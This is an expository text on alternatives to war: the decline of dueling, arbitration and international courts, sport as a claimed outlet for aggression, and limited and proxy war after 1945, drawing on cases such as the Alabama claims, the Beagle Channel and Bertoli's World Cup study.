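The final pressure to end dueling came in the 1840s, when judges became stricter, Parliament changed the law of libel, and the army revised its regulations. The government also refused pensions to the widows of officers who died in duels, so an officer could turn down a challenge for his wife's sake without looking like a coward. Men of all classes took up such excuses so quickly that the historian Antony Simpson concluded many had disliked dueling for years. Each had gone along with it because he expected the others to despise him if he refused.

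Similar laws had little effect in the American South. Kentucky made its officials swear that they had never fought a duel, but prosecutors and juries generally accepted the defense of honor as a reason to kill. The governor who signed Georgia's law of 1809 had killed a man in a duel. When two congressmen fought, Alabama's legislature passed a special act to protect one of them from prosecution. Dueling lasted until around the Civil War, and the legal scholars cited by Ahn and colleagues think the trauma of the war, rather than the law, ended it.

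In France, prosecutors began to treat dueling as attempted murder in 1837. Juries acquitted the defendants in all 34 duels that came before the assize courts over the next five years. Deaths from dueling still fell, from an average of about 24 a year in 1827–34 to about 6 in 1839–43. Men had begun to choose swords, or to fire pistols from farther away. A new code, published in 1836 with the backing of leading aristocrats, allowed a duel over an ordinary insult to end at first blood.

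These safer duels appealed to journalists and politicians, who needed a reputation for courage. After 1870 republicans could regard dueling as a sign of equality, because any man who learned to fence could take part. Duels averaged about 200 a year between 1875 and 1900. The custom died out with the First World War, probably because few Frenchmen who had spent four years in the trenches still thought a slight wound in a duel proved much about a man's courage.

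German duels stayed deadly because the army supported dueling. The sociologist Max Weber observed that the state required its officers to be ready to duel even though its criminal code forbade it. Middle-class men who became officers, or who wanted the same standing, accepted the obligation too. Defeat in 1918 broke up the imperial army, but the Nazi government legalized dueling in 1936 under the supervision of special tribunals. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei date the end of dueling in Germany to 1945.

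## Arbitration and courts between states since 1794

In arbitration, two states let judges they have chosen decide a dispute, and promise beforehand to obey the decision. Adjudication is also binding, but the case goes to a permanent court with its own judges and procedures. A mediator only helps the two sides reach an agreement, and either can refuse it. Argos asked Sparta for arbitration in 420 BC, and Icelandic chieftains relied on it to end their feuds. Regular arbitration between modern states began with a treaty of 1794.

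### The Jay Treaty

In 1794 Britain and the United States were close to war. British warships had seized hundreds of American merchant ships that traded with French colonies. Americans owed British merchants money from before the Revolution. The two governments also disagreed about which river the peace treaty of 1783 meant by the St. Croix, which formed part of the border with Canada. The Jay Treaty sent each dispute to a separate commission. The two governments named equal numbers of members to each commission, and those members chose one more. If they could not agree, they drew lots between two candidates.

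The river commissioners agreed on their third member and reached a unanimous decision in 1798, which both governments accepted. The other two commissions had to draw lots for their last member, and the draw in effect decided which side controlled each one. An American won the draw for the commission on ships, which awarded American shipowners more than ten million dollars. A Briton won the draw for the commission on debts, and the American members walked out in 1799 after losing vote after vote. The debts were settled only because Britain then stopped the work on ships until the United States agreed, in 1802, to pay £600,000.

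### The Alabama claims

During the American Civil War, British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other cruisers that the Confederacy used to destroy Union merchant ships. The United States argued that Britain had broken its duty as a neutral by letting them sail. In May 1871 the two governments agreed to send all these claims to five arbitrators. According to The London Gazette's *Decision and Award*, the British queen, the American president, the king of Italy, the Swiss president and the emperor of Brazil each named one, so neither party chose a majority.

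The arbitration nearly collapsed over the size of the claim. Senator Charles Sumner had argued that British help to the Confederacy doubled the length of the war, which implied a bill of about two billion dollars. When the American case included such "indirect claims," Britain threatened to withdraw. The arbitrators announced in June 1872 that they would not consider them, and in September they ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the ships and cargoes. The British arbitrator, Alexander Cockburn, wrote a 250-page dissent, according to the Library of Congress' *The Alabama Arbitration Geneva 1872* (2023). The award, as printed in The London Gazette, declared every claim "finally settled, barred, and inadmissible," including any that the United States had not presented.

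Britain paid within a year. The sum was less than 5 percent of its government's annual spending, and a war would have put Canada at risk. Britain also had the world's largest merchant fleet and could lose far more than $15.5 million in its next war if neutral countries were free to build raiders, so it had reason to strengthen the rule it had broken. The two countries had also agreed to settle other quarrels by arbitration. American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation* counts four disputes, for which they used all the best-known forms of arbitration. Britain won one in 1877, when a commission on fishing rights awarded it $5.5 million, and the United States paid despite complaints that the amount was too high.

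### Courts in The Hague

In 1899 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited other governments to The Hague, mainly to discuss limits on weapons. They made little progress on this but set up the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Despite its name, it is an office with a list of possible arbitrators, from which two states can pick a panel for their dispute. A second conference in 1907 tried to add a court with permanent judges, but the governments could not agree on how to choose them. Germany led the opposition to compulsory arbitration. Many arbitration treaties of the time exempted disputes that touched a country's honor or vital interests, though these were the disputes most likely to lead to war, as they did in 1914.

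A permanent court with its own judges opened in 1922, under the League of Nations. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, replaced it in 1946. It has 15 judges, who serve for nine years, and it can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. They may agree to bring a particular case, or may have accepted the court's jurisdiction earlier, in a treaty or a general declaration. A state that consented earlier can be sued even if it now objects.

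The United Nations Charter obliges members to obey the International Court of Justice, and a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to act if its opponent does not comply. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such action. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbors. The United States, which had stopped taking part in the case, vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply and never paid compensation.

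### How a ruling can hold

In the earlier example of a war over a prize worth 100, the bargaining range gives A between 40 and 80. A and B may still fail to agree, because A demands 75 and B offers only 45. Suppose a court awards A 55. B now expects A to insist on 55, and A expects B to refuse to give more, so neither gains much by holding out. The economist Thomas Schelling called a point on which people's expectations settle a focal point. The ruling works here without any penalty for defiance, because 55 is within the bargaining range and both sides prefer it to war.

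A ruling outside the range, such as 90 for A, holds only if the penalty for defying it is large enough. Judges who apply the law can easily make such a ruling, since one side may be legally entitled to a whole island.

Huth, Croco and Appel studied territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000 and argued that the law provides a focal point for settlement when the relevant principles are unambiguous and clearly favor one side. Governments in such a dispute may be able to settle without going to court because both can predict what judges would decide.

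Rulings also protect leaders at home, because they can blame the judges for losing land instead of having to defend a choice to give it up in negotiations. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, tested this idea on nearly 1,500 rounds of talks about disputed territory. Leaders turned to legal settlement when they were highly accountable to domestic opponents and when the dispute mattered greatly to the public. Simmons (2002), in *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance*, likewise found that governments were more likely to commit to arbitration when domestic politics kept them from negotiating concessions.

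In 2002 the ICJ awarded the Bakassi peninsula, which Nigerian troops occupied, to Cameroon. Nigeria's government at first objected, and many Nigerians wanted to keep the land. But the government withdrew its troops in 2006, under an agreement that the United Nations secretary-general helped arrange, and completed the handover two years later. A Nigerian president probably would not have given up Bakassi in ordinary talks.

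The remaining pressure to comply is reputation. In Simmons's account, a government weighs the territory it would lose by complying against the damage defiance would do to its reputation at home and abroad. A government known for ignoring awards may find it harder to get other states to sign agreements with it. How much this matters depends on how badly it needs those agreements, and a powerful state can often do without them.

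Sometimes a court rules for the state that has already won the fighting. Chad drove Libyan forces out of most of its north in 1987, and in 1994 the ICJ awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, which Libya still held. Libya left within four months, having little reason to think that another war would go better.

### How often governments comply

*The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006) reports that governments resolved dozens of territorial disputes through arbitration or courts in the twentieth century. Latin American states used arbitration more than any others. *Compliance and non compliance with international norms* counts about 22 of their territorial arbitrations since the late nineteenth century and finds that the parties complied in 10 or 11.

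Ginsburg and McAdams found in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004) that states had complied with about two-thirds of the International Court of Justice's judgments. States complied more often when both had agreed to bring the case than when one had relied on the other's earlier consent to the court's jurisdiction.

These rates depend on what counts as compliance and when a researcher checks. A case in which a government protests for several years and then withdraws counts as a failure in some studies and a success in others. The rates also don't show whether rulings work better than negotiation, since states break negotiated agreements too.

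Two studies made that comparison, using records of attempts to settle claims in the Americas and Western Europe since 1816. *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements* (Mitchell and Hensel, 2007) looked at claims to land, rivers and the sea, and found that states were more likely to carry out a settlement if it came from a binding decision than if they had negotiated it by themselves. *The Effectiveness of International Arbitration and Adjudication* (Gent and Shannon, 2010) looked at whether attempts to settle territorial claims ended them, and found that binding decisions did so more often than direct talks or mediation.

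### Disputes that states are willing to lose

A government that is unwilling to lose a dispute can usually keep it out of court. The disputes that judges decide may therefore be the ones that would have ended peacefully anyway.

Suppose that 20 of 100 disputes are mild and 80 are bitter. Settlements of mild disputes hold 90 percent of the time and settlements of bitter ones 40 percent, whoever arranges them. If governments send most of the mild disputes to court and negotiate over most of the bitter ones, the results look like this:

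| Method | Mild disputes | Bitter disputes | Settlements that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 18 | 2 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Negotiation | 2 | 78 | 33 of 80 (41%) |

In this example, the court appears to be twice as effective as negotiation but actually makes no difference. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing disputes with a similar value of territory, balance of power and history of fighting. But they cannot measure how willing a government privately was to lose. States comply more often in ICJ cases that both agreed to bring, as one would expect if willingness explains much of the courts' success.

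The evidence on domestic cover, however, suggests a bias in the opposite direction. If leaders go to court because their opponents at home have made concessions impossible, courts receive some disputes that are harder than average, and a simple comparison could make rulings look less effective than they are. The two biases may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. The studies best support the modest conclusion that courts help governments that already want to end a dispute but cannot risk being seen to give way. There is little sign that courts restrain a government that would rather fight.

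### Who should choose the judges?

In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005), Eric Posner and John Yoo draw a lesson about tribunal design from the selection problem. They argue that states do best with dependent judges, whom the two parties appoint for a single dispute. These judges know that governments will not rehire them after an unacceptable decision, so they look for a result that both sides prefer to conflict. A permanent judge with a fixed term is freer to favor a legal ideal or the interests of other countries. When that happens, states ignore the decision or stop bringing cases.

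Posner and Yoo compared how often states used and obeyed various tribunals, and concluded that independence did not make tribunals more effective. They treated the European Union's court as a special case because the member states were already moving toward political union.

Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year in *Why States Create International Tribunals*. They pointed out that governments had continued to set up independent courts, which would be odd if such courts served them badly. They also objected to comparing tribunals that do different jobs. An arbitrator in a boundary case has to satisfy two governments, while a trade or human rights court has to make the promises of many governments believable, including promises to people who had no part in negotiating them. A judge whom the accused government could replace could not do that. In their view, states want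 "constrained independence," in which judges decide freely but governments control which cases reach them, can rewrite the rules, and choose new judges when terms end.

For a dispute between two states that might fight, Posner and Yoo's case for dependent arbitrators seems stronger, because a ruling outside the bargaining range can be worse than none. But dependent arbitrators may also walk out, as the American commissioners on the debts did in 1799. In a book reviewed by E-International Relations, Siniver argues that states often restrict arbitrators so tightly that they cannot reach a fair compromise, and then conclude that arbitration does not suit territorial disputes.

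### The Beagle Channel

Chile and Argentina both claimed Picton, Nueva and Lennox, three small islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. In 1971 they agreed to arbitration by five ICJ judges whom both governments had accepted. An earlier treaty made the British crown the formal arbitrator, but the crown could only approve or reject the judges' decision.

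The award, published in May 1977, gave all three islands to Chile. The islands had few inhabitants, but under the emerging law of the sea they could entitle Chile to waters stretching far into the Atlantic. Argentina had long held that Chile belonged in the Pacific and Argentina in the Atlantic. Argentina had also changed governments since agreeing to arbitrate, as a new military junta had seized power in 1976. In January 1978 Argentina declared the award null and void.

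Direct talks failed, and the junta planned to land troops on the islands in December 1978. Storms delayed the fleet. With an invasion perhaps hours away, Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, and both governments accepted. In January 1979 they signed an agreement in Montevideo to let the pope mediate and to refrain from force.

The pope proposed terms in December 1980 that left the islands to Chile but limited its rights in the surrounding ocean. Chile accepted, but Argentina's junta never gave a clear answer. The junta lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982 and gave up power the following year. Argentina's new civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín, put a settlement to a non-binding referendum, and about 80 percent of voters approved it. The two countries signed a treaty in November 1984 under which Chile kept the islands and Argentina got most of the disputed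 sea.

The arbitrators had ruled on the islands, but the mediator could also negotiate over the water, which allowed him to limit Argentina's losses. He also had influence the judges lacked, because both countries were overwhelmingly Catholic and neither junta wanted to be seen defying the pope. The mediation prevented a war in 1978, but it produced a treaty only after Argentina had lost a different war and changed its government.

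The case also weakens the strongest version of the selection argument, because Argentina submitted a dispute that its later rulers were not willing to lose. The award was still of some use. Chile today has the three islands the judges gave it, and the pope's proposal started from that part of their decision.

### The South China Sea

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both China and the Philippines have joined, allows one member to take some disputes to binding arbitration without the other's fresh consent. In 2006, China opted out of such arbitration for disputes over sea boundaries. When the Philippines started a case in 2013, China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about who owned the islands, which the convention does not cover.

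The tribunal decided it could rule on most of the Philippine claims without deciding who owned the disputed islands and reefs. In July 2016 it found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea, and that China had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration. China declared the award null and void. The new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, hoped for Chinese investment and did little to press China to comply.

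The award did not make China withdraw. Chinese coast guard ships have continued to block Philippine boats and spray them with water cannon, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in a clash at Second Thomas Shoal in June 2024. But the award gave other governments a common legal position to support, and many have called on China to respect it. China evidently values control of the sea more than the reputation it has lost.

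### Guyana and Venezuela

Venezuela claims the Essequibo region, about two-thirds of Guyana. In 1899 an arbitration tribunal awarded most of the disputed land to British Guiana, as Guyana was then called. In *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* (2026), Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses that a joint commission then marked the border on the ground, that both sides signed an agreement accepting it in 1905, and that Venezuela rejected the award only in 1962, six decades after it was made. By then Venezuela had new grounds for complaint, because one of its former lawyers had alleged, in a memorandum published posthumously in 1949, that the tribunal's Russian president made a secret deal with the British judges.

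Guyana took the matter to the ICJ in 2018, and the court ruled in 2020 that it had jurisdiction to decide whether the award was valid. Venezuela denies that the court has jurisdiction, but it argued for its claim there in May 2026, as World Oil's *Offshore oil dispute drives Venezuela-Guyana case at International Court* (2026) reports. The hearings ended on May 11, according to Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026).

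In November Venezuela's acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, refused to recognize the court or any of its decisions. *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba* (De La Cruz, 2026) reports that the government wants direct negotiations under a 1966 agreement. *Guyana rules out talks with Venezuela over Essequibo* (Jamaica Observer, 2026) reports that Guyana refused such talks and promised to obey the ruling. The court has not announced a date, but observers expect a decision in early 2027.

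Guyana still governs the region, so if Guyana wins, Venezuela can reject the ruling without giving anything up. For the same reason, the ruling could hold in practice without Venezuela's agreement. Delay also causes economic losses. Kaieteur News' *Exxon ready to explore north-west Stabroek after ICJ ruling* (2026) describes how the dispute has kept ExxonMobil out of part of its offshore oil block. Simmons argues that governments seek territorial settlements to end losses of this kind.

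### Thailand and Cambodia

In 1962 the ICJ awarded Cambodia the temple of Preah Vihear, on a cliff at its border with Thailand. Thailand had unsuccessfully challenged the court's jurisdiction, but it took part in the case and withdrew its forces from the temple under protest. The two armies fought near the temple between 2008 and 2011, and in 2013 the court clarified that the land around it was Cambodian too. Other parts of the border remained unsettled. In 2025 Cambodia asked to take disputes there to the ICJ. Thailand refused, and fighting in July and December killed dozens of people. Cambodian leaders still appeal to the 1962 judgment. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Senate President Highlights the International Law as Foundation* (2026) reports that Hun Sen, the former prime minister, circulated a Thai scholar's article about it in July 2026.

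In a separate dispute over the Gulf of Thailand, Cambodia has begun compulsory conciliation under the law of the sea convention after Thailand ended a framework for talks, South China Morning Post's *Thailand to join UN maritime arbitration with Cambodia* (2026) reports. Despite the headline, conciliation is closer to mediation than to arbitration. One state can oblige the other to take part, but the conciliators can only recommend terms.

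Thailand agreed in June to take part but suspended other two-way talks about the border (The Straits Times, *Thailand to join UN maritime arbitration with Cambodia, halts other two-way talks*, 2026). Its foreign minister later said that Cambodia had "closed the door" to talks about the land border. Cambodia replied in a statement that the two matters were separate (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Cambodia Rejects Claim That UNCLOS Process Has Stalled Land Border Talks*, 2026). The legal process over the sea had thus become a new grievance in the dispute over the land border, where soldiers are deployed.

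Cambodia and Thailand appeared before the conciliators in September, and The Jakarta Post's *Cambodia 'playing the victim', Thailand tells global mediators* (2026) suggests that neither was friendly. Australia was also reluctant to take part when Timor-Leste began the first compulsory conciliation under the convention in 2016. It challenged the conciliators' authority and lost, but two years later it signed a treaty setting a permanent sea boundary.

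## Sport as a replacement for group conflict

Unlike a court ruling, a football match between two states doesn't settle who owns a disputed island. People who call sport a substitute for war therefore usually think it works by using up an urge to fight, which makes war less likely whatever the two sides disagree about.

### The outlet theory

Konrad Lorenz made the best-known case for sport as a replacement for group conflict in *On Aggression* (1963). He believed that aggression builds up in people, as it does in animals, even without provocation, and must eventually be released. He regarded sport as a ritualized form of fighting that releases it under rules. He valued international contests most, because they gave patriotic enthusiasm a harmless outlet and let people from rival nations get to know each other.

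As late as 1988, the sociologist Robert Nisbet credited football, hockey and boxing with relieving pressures that once had no outlets except wars, madhouses and public hangings. Liberty Fund reprints the passage in *Nisbet on how violent, contact sports like football redirect people's energies away from war*.

The sociologists Norbert Elias and Eric Dunning have a different theory from Lorenz's, although writers often group the three together. In *Quest for Excitement* (1986), Elias and Dunning argue that people in orderly societies must control strong feelings nearly all the time, which makes life dull. Sport lets people get excited within limits. It creates tension as well as releasing it, which is why a goalless match can be gripping and a 9–0 win can be boring.

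Elias also argued that peace came first and sport followed. In his account, eighteenth-century English landowners learned to hand over power, rather than take up arms, when they lost a vote, and the same class wrote rules for its pastimes. If that is right, sport is a sign that a society has already found other ways to settle its disputes.

George Orwell thought international sport increased hostility between nations. In *The Sporting Spirit* (1945), written after the Soviet football club Dynamo toured Britain, he called serious sport "war minus the shooting." He worried less about the players than about the spectators, who come to believe that running and kicking a ball are tests of national virtue. But he did not consider sport a main cause of rivalry between nations. He thought the craze for big matches had the same causes as nationalism and then added to the ill will.

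### Sipes's test

In 1973 the anthropologist Richard Sipes tested the theory that sport is an outlet for aggression. If all societies have about the same amount of aggression to discharge, those with violent sports should fight fewer wars. But if each society teaches a single attitude to violence in every part of life, violent sports should be more common in warlike societies.

Sipes used ethnographers' reports to pick ten warlike societies and ten peaceful ones, and then checked whether each had combative sports. Goh quotes a definition of such sports from later work by Garry Chick and John Loy. Opponents try to inflict real or symbolic injury or to gain territory on the playing field, or the game is plainly a mock war. Sipes found this pattern:

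| | Combative sports | No combative sports |
|---|---|---|
| Warlike societies | 9 | 1 |
| Peaceful societies | 2 | 8 |

If sport and war were unrelated, a split this lopsided in the same direction would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Sipes also compared the popularity of several sports in the United States with the country's military activity between 1920 and 1970, and found no sign that one fell as the other rose.

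Twenty societies is a small sample, but later work is consistent with the finding. Deaner and Smith cite a 1997 study by Chick, Loy and Andrew Miracle that links combative games to homicide. Carol and Melvin Ember, in *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004), cite the same study alongside Sipes as evidence that war and warlike sports tend to occur together.

This is strong evidence against the idea that every society has the same store of aggression to get rid of, but it does not show how sport affects a particular society. Suppose a warlike people would carry out ten raids a year without sport, and wrestling reduces this to eight. Their peaceful neighbors do not wrestle and carry out one raid a year. A researcher comparing the two would find more raids among the people who wrestle, even though wrestling prevented two raids a year.

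Frequent war and combative games probably go together because war gives people a reason to raise tough boys. Ember and Ember found that societies with more war did more to train boys to be aggressive. The training was weaker where an outside power had stopped the fighting, especially if this happened more than ten years before anthropologists first described the society. That order of events suggests that war leads to the training, and combative games may simply be part of it.

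More direct evidence, from individual spectators, also counts against the outlet theory. The psychologists Jeffrey Goldstein and Robert Arms questioned men before and after an Army–Navy game of American football and found them more hostile afterward, whichever team they supported. Hostility did not rise among men at a gymnastics meet. A study of professional American football, cited in *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences* (Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, 2019), found that men's violence against their partners rose by 10 percent after the home team unexpectedly lost.

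In 1999, Wann, Carlson and colleagues wrote in *Beliefs in symbolic catharsis* that earlier research had consistently refuted the idea that aggression reduces later aggression, although a substantial share of the public still believed it. Lorenz himself said in a 1974 interview that he now strongly doubted whether watching sport released any aggression.

### Countries that just reached the World Cup

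Angry spectators do not necessarily make a government more aggressive. To test whether sport does, a researcher would ideally choose at random which countries went to a big tournament. The political scientist Andrew Bertoli noticed that World Cup qualification sometimes comes close to this, because little but luck may separate a country that finishes one point above the qualifying cutoff from one that finishes one point below it.

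Bertoli collected 142 cases between 1958 and 2010 in which a country narrowly qualified for the soccer World Cup or narrowly missed it. The two groups were similar in wealth, politics and past aggression. He measured aggression by counting the militarized disputes each country started, meaning occasions when it explicitly threatened, displayed or used force against another state.

The countries that qualified for the World Cup became considerably more aggressive that year, and the difference between them and the countries that missed out was very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was larger in non-democracies and in countries where football was the most popular sport. Qualifiers' disputes also escalated further. On a scale from 1 (a threat of force) to 20 (the start of a war), their median over the next two years was 15, compared with 11 for the countries that missed out. Bertoli found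 a similar rise in aggression in 78 narrow cases from regional championships.

The outlet theory predicts instead that the countries with the most football to watch would have calmed down. The design also accounts for Orwell's point that nationalism produces both the matches and the hostility, because countries on either side of the cutoff should be about equally nationalistic beforehand.

Bertoli also looked at pairs of countries that played each other at the World Cup. According to Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017), nine of these pairs had at least one dispute beforehand and 14 did afterward, while total disputes rose from nine to 21. This evidence is weaker because the numbers are small and it only compares disputes before and after the matches. In later work with George Yin, described in Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware*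 (2018), Bertoli estimated that meeting at the tournament raised the chance of a fall in trade between two countries by 12 percent.

These results make it hard to argue that the World Cup prevents wars, but they do not mean that it causes them, because most militarized disputes stop well short of war.

### Fans and teammates

Sport seems to have a better effect on people who are on the same side. Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues studied how victories by national football teams affected relations between ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa. They used surveys of more than 37,000 people in 25 countries, interviewed within 15 days of one of 69 official matches. Nobody had planned the surveys around the matches, so people interviewed just after a win should otherwise have resembled those interviewed just before it.

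After a win, the share of people who felt more attached to their ethnic group than to their country fell by about 4 percentage points, from a base of roughly 14 percent. Trust in people from other ethnic groups rose by 30 percent, though that question appeared in only one round of the survey. Wins in friendly matches had no such effect on identity, while wins over traditional rivals had a larger effect than other official wins.

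The researchers then compared countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations with countries that narrowly failed to. The qualifiers had about 8 percent fewer violent incidents at home over the next six months than would be expected if they had not qualified.

That last result is disputed. Delpeyrou and Simone Bertoli (a different Bertoli) replicated *Building Nations through Shared Experiences* in 2024 and reported 41 errors in the choice of the 109 cases. Correcting these made the evidence much weaker, and several versions of the analysis showed no significant effect. Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante replied that most of these were defensible choices, but in their *Correction to "Building Nations through Shared Experiences"* (2024), they removed six cases that did not belong and added six they had missed. The corrected analysis still showed a fall in violence, but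 it was only just statistically significant. The survey results are more convincing than the result on violence.

*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* reports an experiment by Salma Mousa in northern Iraq among people whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Many of the displaced Christians believed that their Muslim neighbors had helped the attackers. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian soccer teams for two-month leagues and gave each team three extra players, randomly assigning some teams Muslims and the others more Christians.

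Christians on the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to be training with Muslims six months after the league ended. They were also 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, so they felt goodwill towards some of their opponents too.

The effect of playing on a mixed team did not extend to strangers. Mousa gave every player a voucher for a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul, a 40-minute drive away, and invited them all to a mixed social evening. Christians from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or attend the evening. They also did not report being more comfortable with having Muslim neighbors.

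The three studies are compatible because they measured relations between different people:

| Study | Relations measured | On the same side in sport? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertoli | One state and other states | No | More military disputes |
| Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues | Ethnic groups within a country | Yes, as supporters | More trust, perhaps less violence |
| Mousa | Christian players and Muslims in their league | Yes, or in the same league | More contact and goodwill |
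| Mousa | Christian players and Muslim strangers | No shared sport | No detectable change |

Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues say Bertoli's result is consistent with theirs, since a stronger national identity may come at the expense of outsiders. Their African surveys were too imprecise to show whether wins made people dislike foreigners more. However, *Sports nationalism and xenophobia* (Pinto, 2024) found evidence that international football matches increased hostility to immigrants in Germany.

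### The "Football War" of 1969

The best-known claim that sport caused a war concerns El Salvador and Honduras. Their football teams played three times in June 1969 to decide which would stay in World Cup qualifying. Each won at home, Honduras on June 8 and El Salvador on June 15, and El Salvador won the playoff 3–2 in Mexico City on June 27. On July 14 the Salvadoran army invaded Honduras. The fighting lasted about four days and probably killed two or three thousand people.

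The quarrel between El Salvador and Honduras was much older than the matches. About 300,000 Salvadorans lived in Honduras, many on farmland they had no title to. Before the first match, the Honduran government had begun to evict them under a land reform that favored people born in Honduras. In *Scarcity and Survival in Central America* (1979), the anthropologist William Durham traces the conflict to large landowners in both countries, who had displaced small farmers. The two governments also disagreed about parts of their border.

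The football did make things worse. Salvadoran crowds harassed the Honduran team and attacked its supporters at the second match. Hondurans then took revenge on Salvadorans living in Honduras, and thousands fled across the border. El Salvador broke off diplomatic relations in the week of the playoff, accusing Honduras of failing to protect the Salvadorans there.

Egypt and Algeria, which had no such land dispute, also met in a World Cup playoff, in November 2009, after several days of violence surrounding their previous match. Egypt recalled its ambassador, but neither country took military action. The matches of 1969 would probably have led to something similar if there had been no evictions, though the evictions might still have led to war without the matches, perhaps later.

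El Salvador beat Honduras in a 1969 World Cup qualifying playoff and invaded it 17 days later, so the match certainly did not discharge El Salvador's aggression. The result had no bearing on who could farm in Honduras or where the border ran. The International Court of Justice settled the disputed stretches of border in 1992.

### Matches as diplomacy

Governments have also used sport to improve relations. In April 1971 China invited the American table tennis team to visit, although the two countries had no diplomatic relations. The two governments had already been exchanging secret messages through Pakistan, and the team's visit let both show their own people that relations were improving. President Nixon went to Beijing ten months later. The Americans were far weaker players than the Chinese, so nobody's national pride depended on the score. Orwell had similarly suggested in 1945 that if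 Britain had to send a team to the Soviet Union, it should send a second-rate one that was sure to lose.

Cricket between India and Pakistan has tended to follow politics. India toured Pakistan in 2004, after the two governments had agreed to a ceasefire and new talks, and regular tours stopped again after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. A simple comparison of years with and without cricket would show that the years with cricket were more peaceful, even though the peace came before the cricket.

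Football's most famous appeal for peace came in October 2005, when Ivory Coast, then divided by civil war, qualified for the World Cup. The striker Didier Drogba begged his compatriots on television to lay down their weapons and hold elections, according to africapractice. Large-scale fighting had mostly stopped by then, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in 2007. Drogba's appeal may have helped, but the election, finally held in 2010, led to a new war between the two candidates' supporters.

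Dartmouth reports that Andrew Bertoli would keep countries with military disputes from playing each other. European football's governing body kept Armenia and Azerbaijan apart in this way for years.

### Playing for the disputed prize

None of these matches replaced a fight over something that both sides wanted. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, war is still worth 40 to A and 20 to B after a football match, because the winner has no claim to any of the prize. The Enga's staged battles did not transfer land either, but the clans within each tribe had to end their ordinary wars before taking part. FIFA, which runs the World Cup, has no similar requirement for the countries that enter.

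A match could in principle settle a dispute in place of a war. Writers often say that Native American nations in the southeastern United States used stickball, a rough relative of lacrosse, in this way. One of the most specific stories, a tradition written down long afterward, is that the Choctaws and the Creeks played a game in about 1790 for the right to a beaver pond. The Creeks won, but a fight broke out after the game and grew into a battle that killed many people on both sides.

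## Limited war and proxy war since 1945

In a limited war, armies fight over the disputed prize itself but with limits, such as aiming for less than the enemy's surrender, leaving some weapons unused or keeping the fighting inside one territory. In a proxy war, a state fights a rival indirectly, usually by sending money, weapons or advisers to another government or a rebel group. The United States and the Soviet Union fought both kinds of war after 1945 but avoided an open war with each other, which could have become nuclear.

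### Limits without a treaty

Enemies can seldom negotiate limits in the middle of a war. Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that they can still settle on the same limit if it is conspicuous enough to serve as a focal point. In one of his puzzles, two commanders who cannot communicate each mark on a map the line their troops will occupy. Their troops avoid a clash only if the lines match. Most people who tried the puzzle drew their line along the river. Among the rest, only one of 56 possible pairings matched.

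The loser accepts a river as the boundary even if it gives the other side much more land, because no other line stands out. A bargainer who has demanded 60 percent can hold firm after retreating to 50, but one who retreats to 49 looks likely to keep conceding.

A lasting limit has to be a difference in kind rather than degree. Armies in the Second World War could recognize a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Similarly, a government can show that it is staying out of a ground war by sending only weapons, but once it sends a few soldiers, it cannot show how many more will follow. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling observed that one company of American infantry in an Israeli war would look like deeper involvement than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

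The most important of these limits is the one on using nuclear weapons. By about 1960, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so the amount of damage no longer distinguished the two. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had called the distinction false in 1953 and wanted to remove it. Schelling thought it worth protecting because no other line was equally obvious. If one side used a small nuclear weapon, neither would know what sizes or targets the other still considered off limits.

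That uncertainty can also deter governments from breaking a limit, even with no judge to punish them. But it deters a government only if that government would rather lose the limited war than risk a wider one. Schelling claimed to explain where enemies would look for limits, but not how often they would find them.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The United States led a United Nations force to the South's defense, and China entered the war on the North's side that autumn. The United States did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons. According to a passage by Schelling reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Communist forces did not attack the American bases in Japan, the vital port of Pusan or, except with shore batteries, American ships. The front settled near the 38th parallel, the line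 that had divided the two Koreas before the war.

Soviet pilots also fought secretly in the Korean War, flying combat missions in Chinese uniforms from November 1950. According to the Wilson Center's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953), they could at first fly only as far as the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and the coast. Later they could protect targets up to 75 kilometers inside North Korea. The corps claimed to have shot down 1,097 aircraft and reported losing 110 pilots and 319 aircraft of its own. American records show far fewer losses than the Soviets claimed, but airmen of the two superpowers were clearly killing each other for more than two years.

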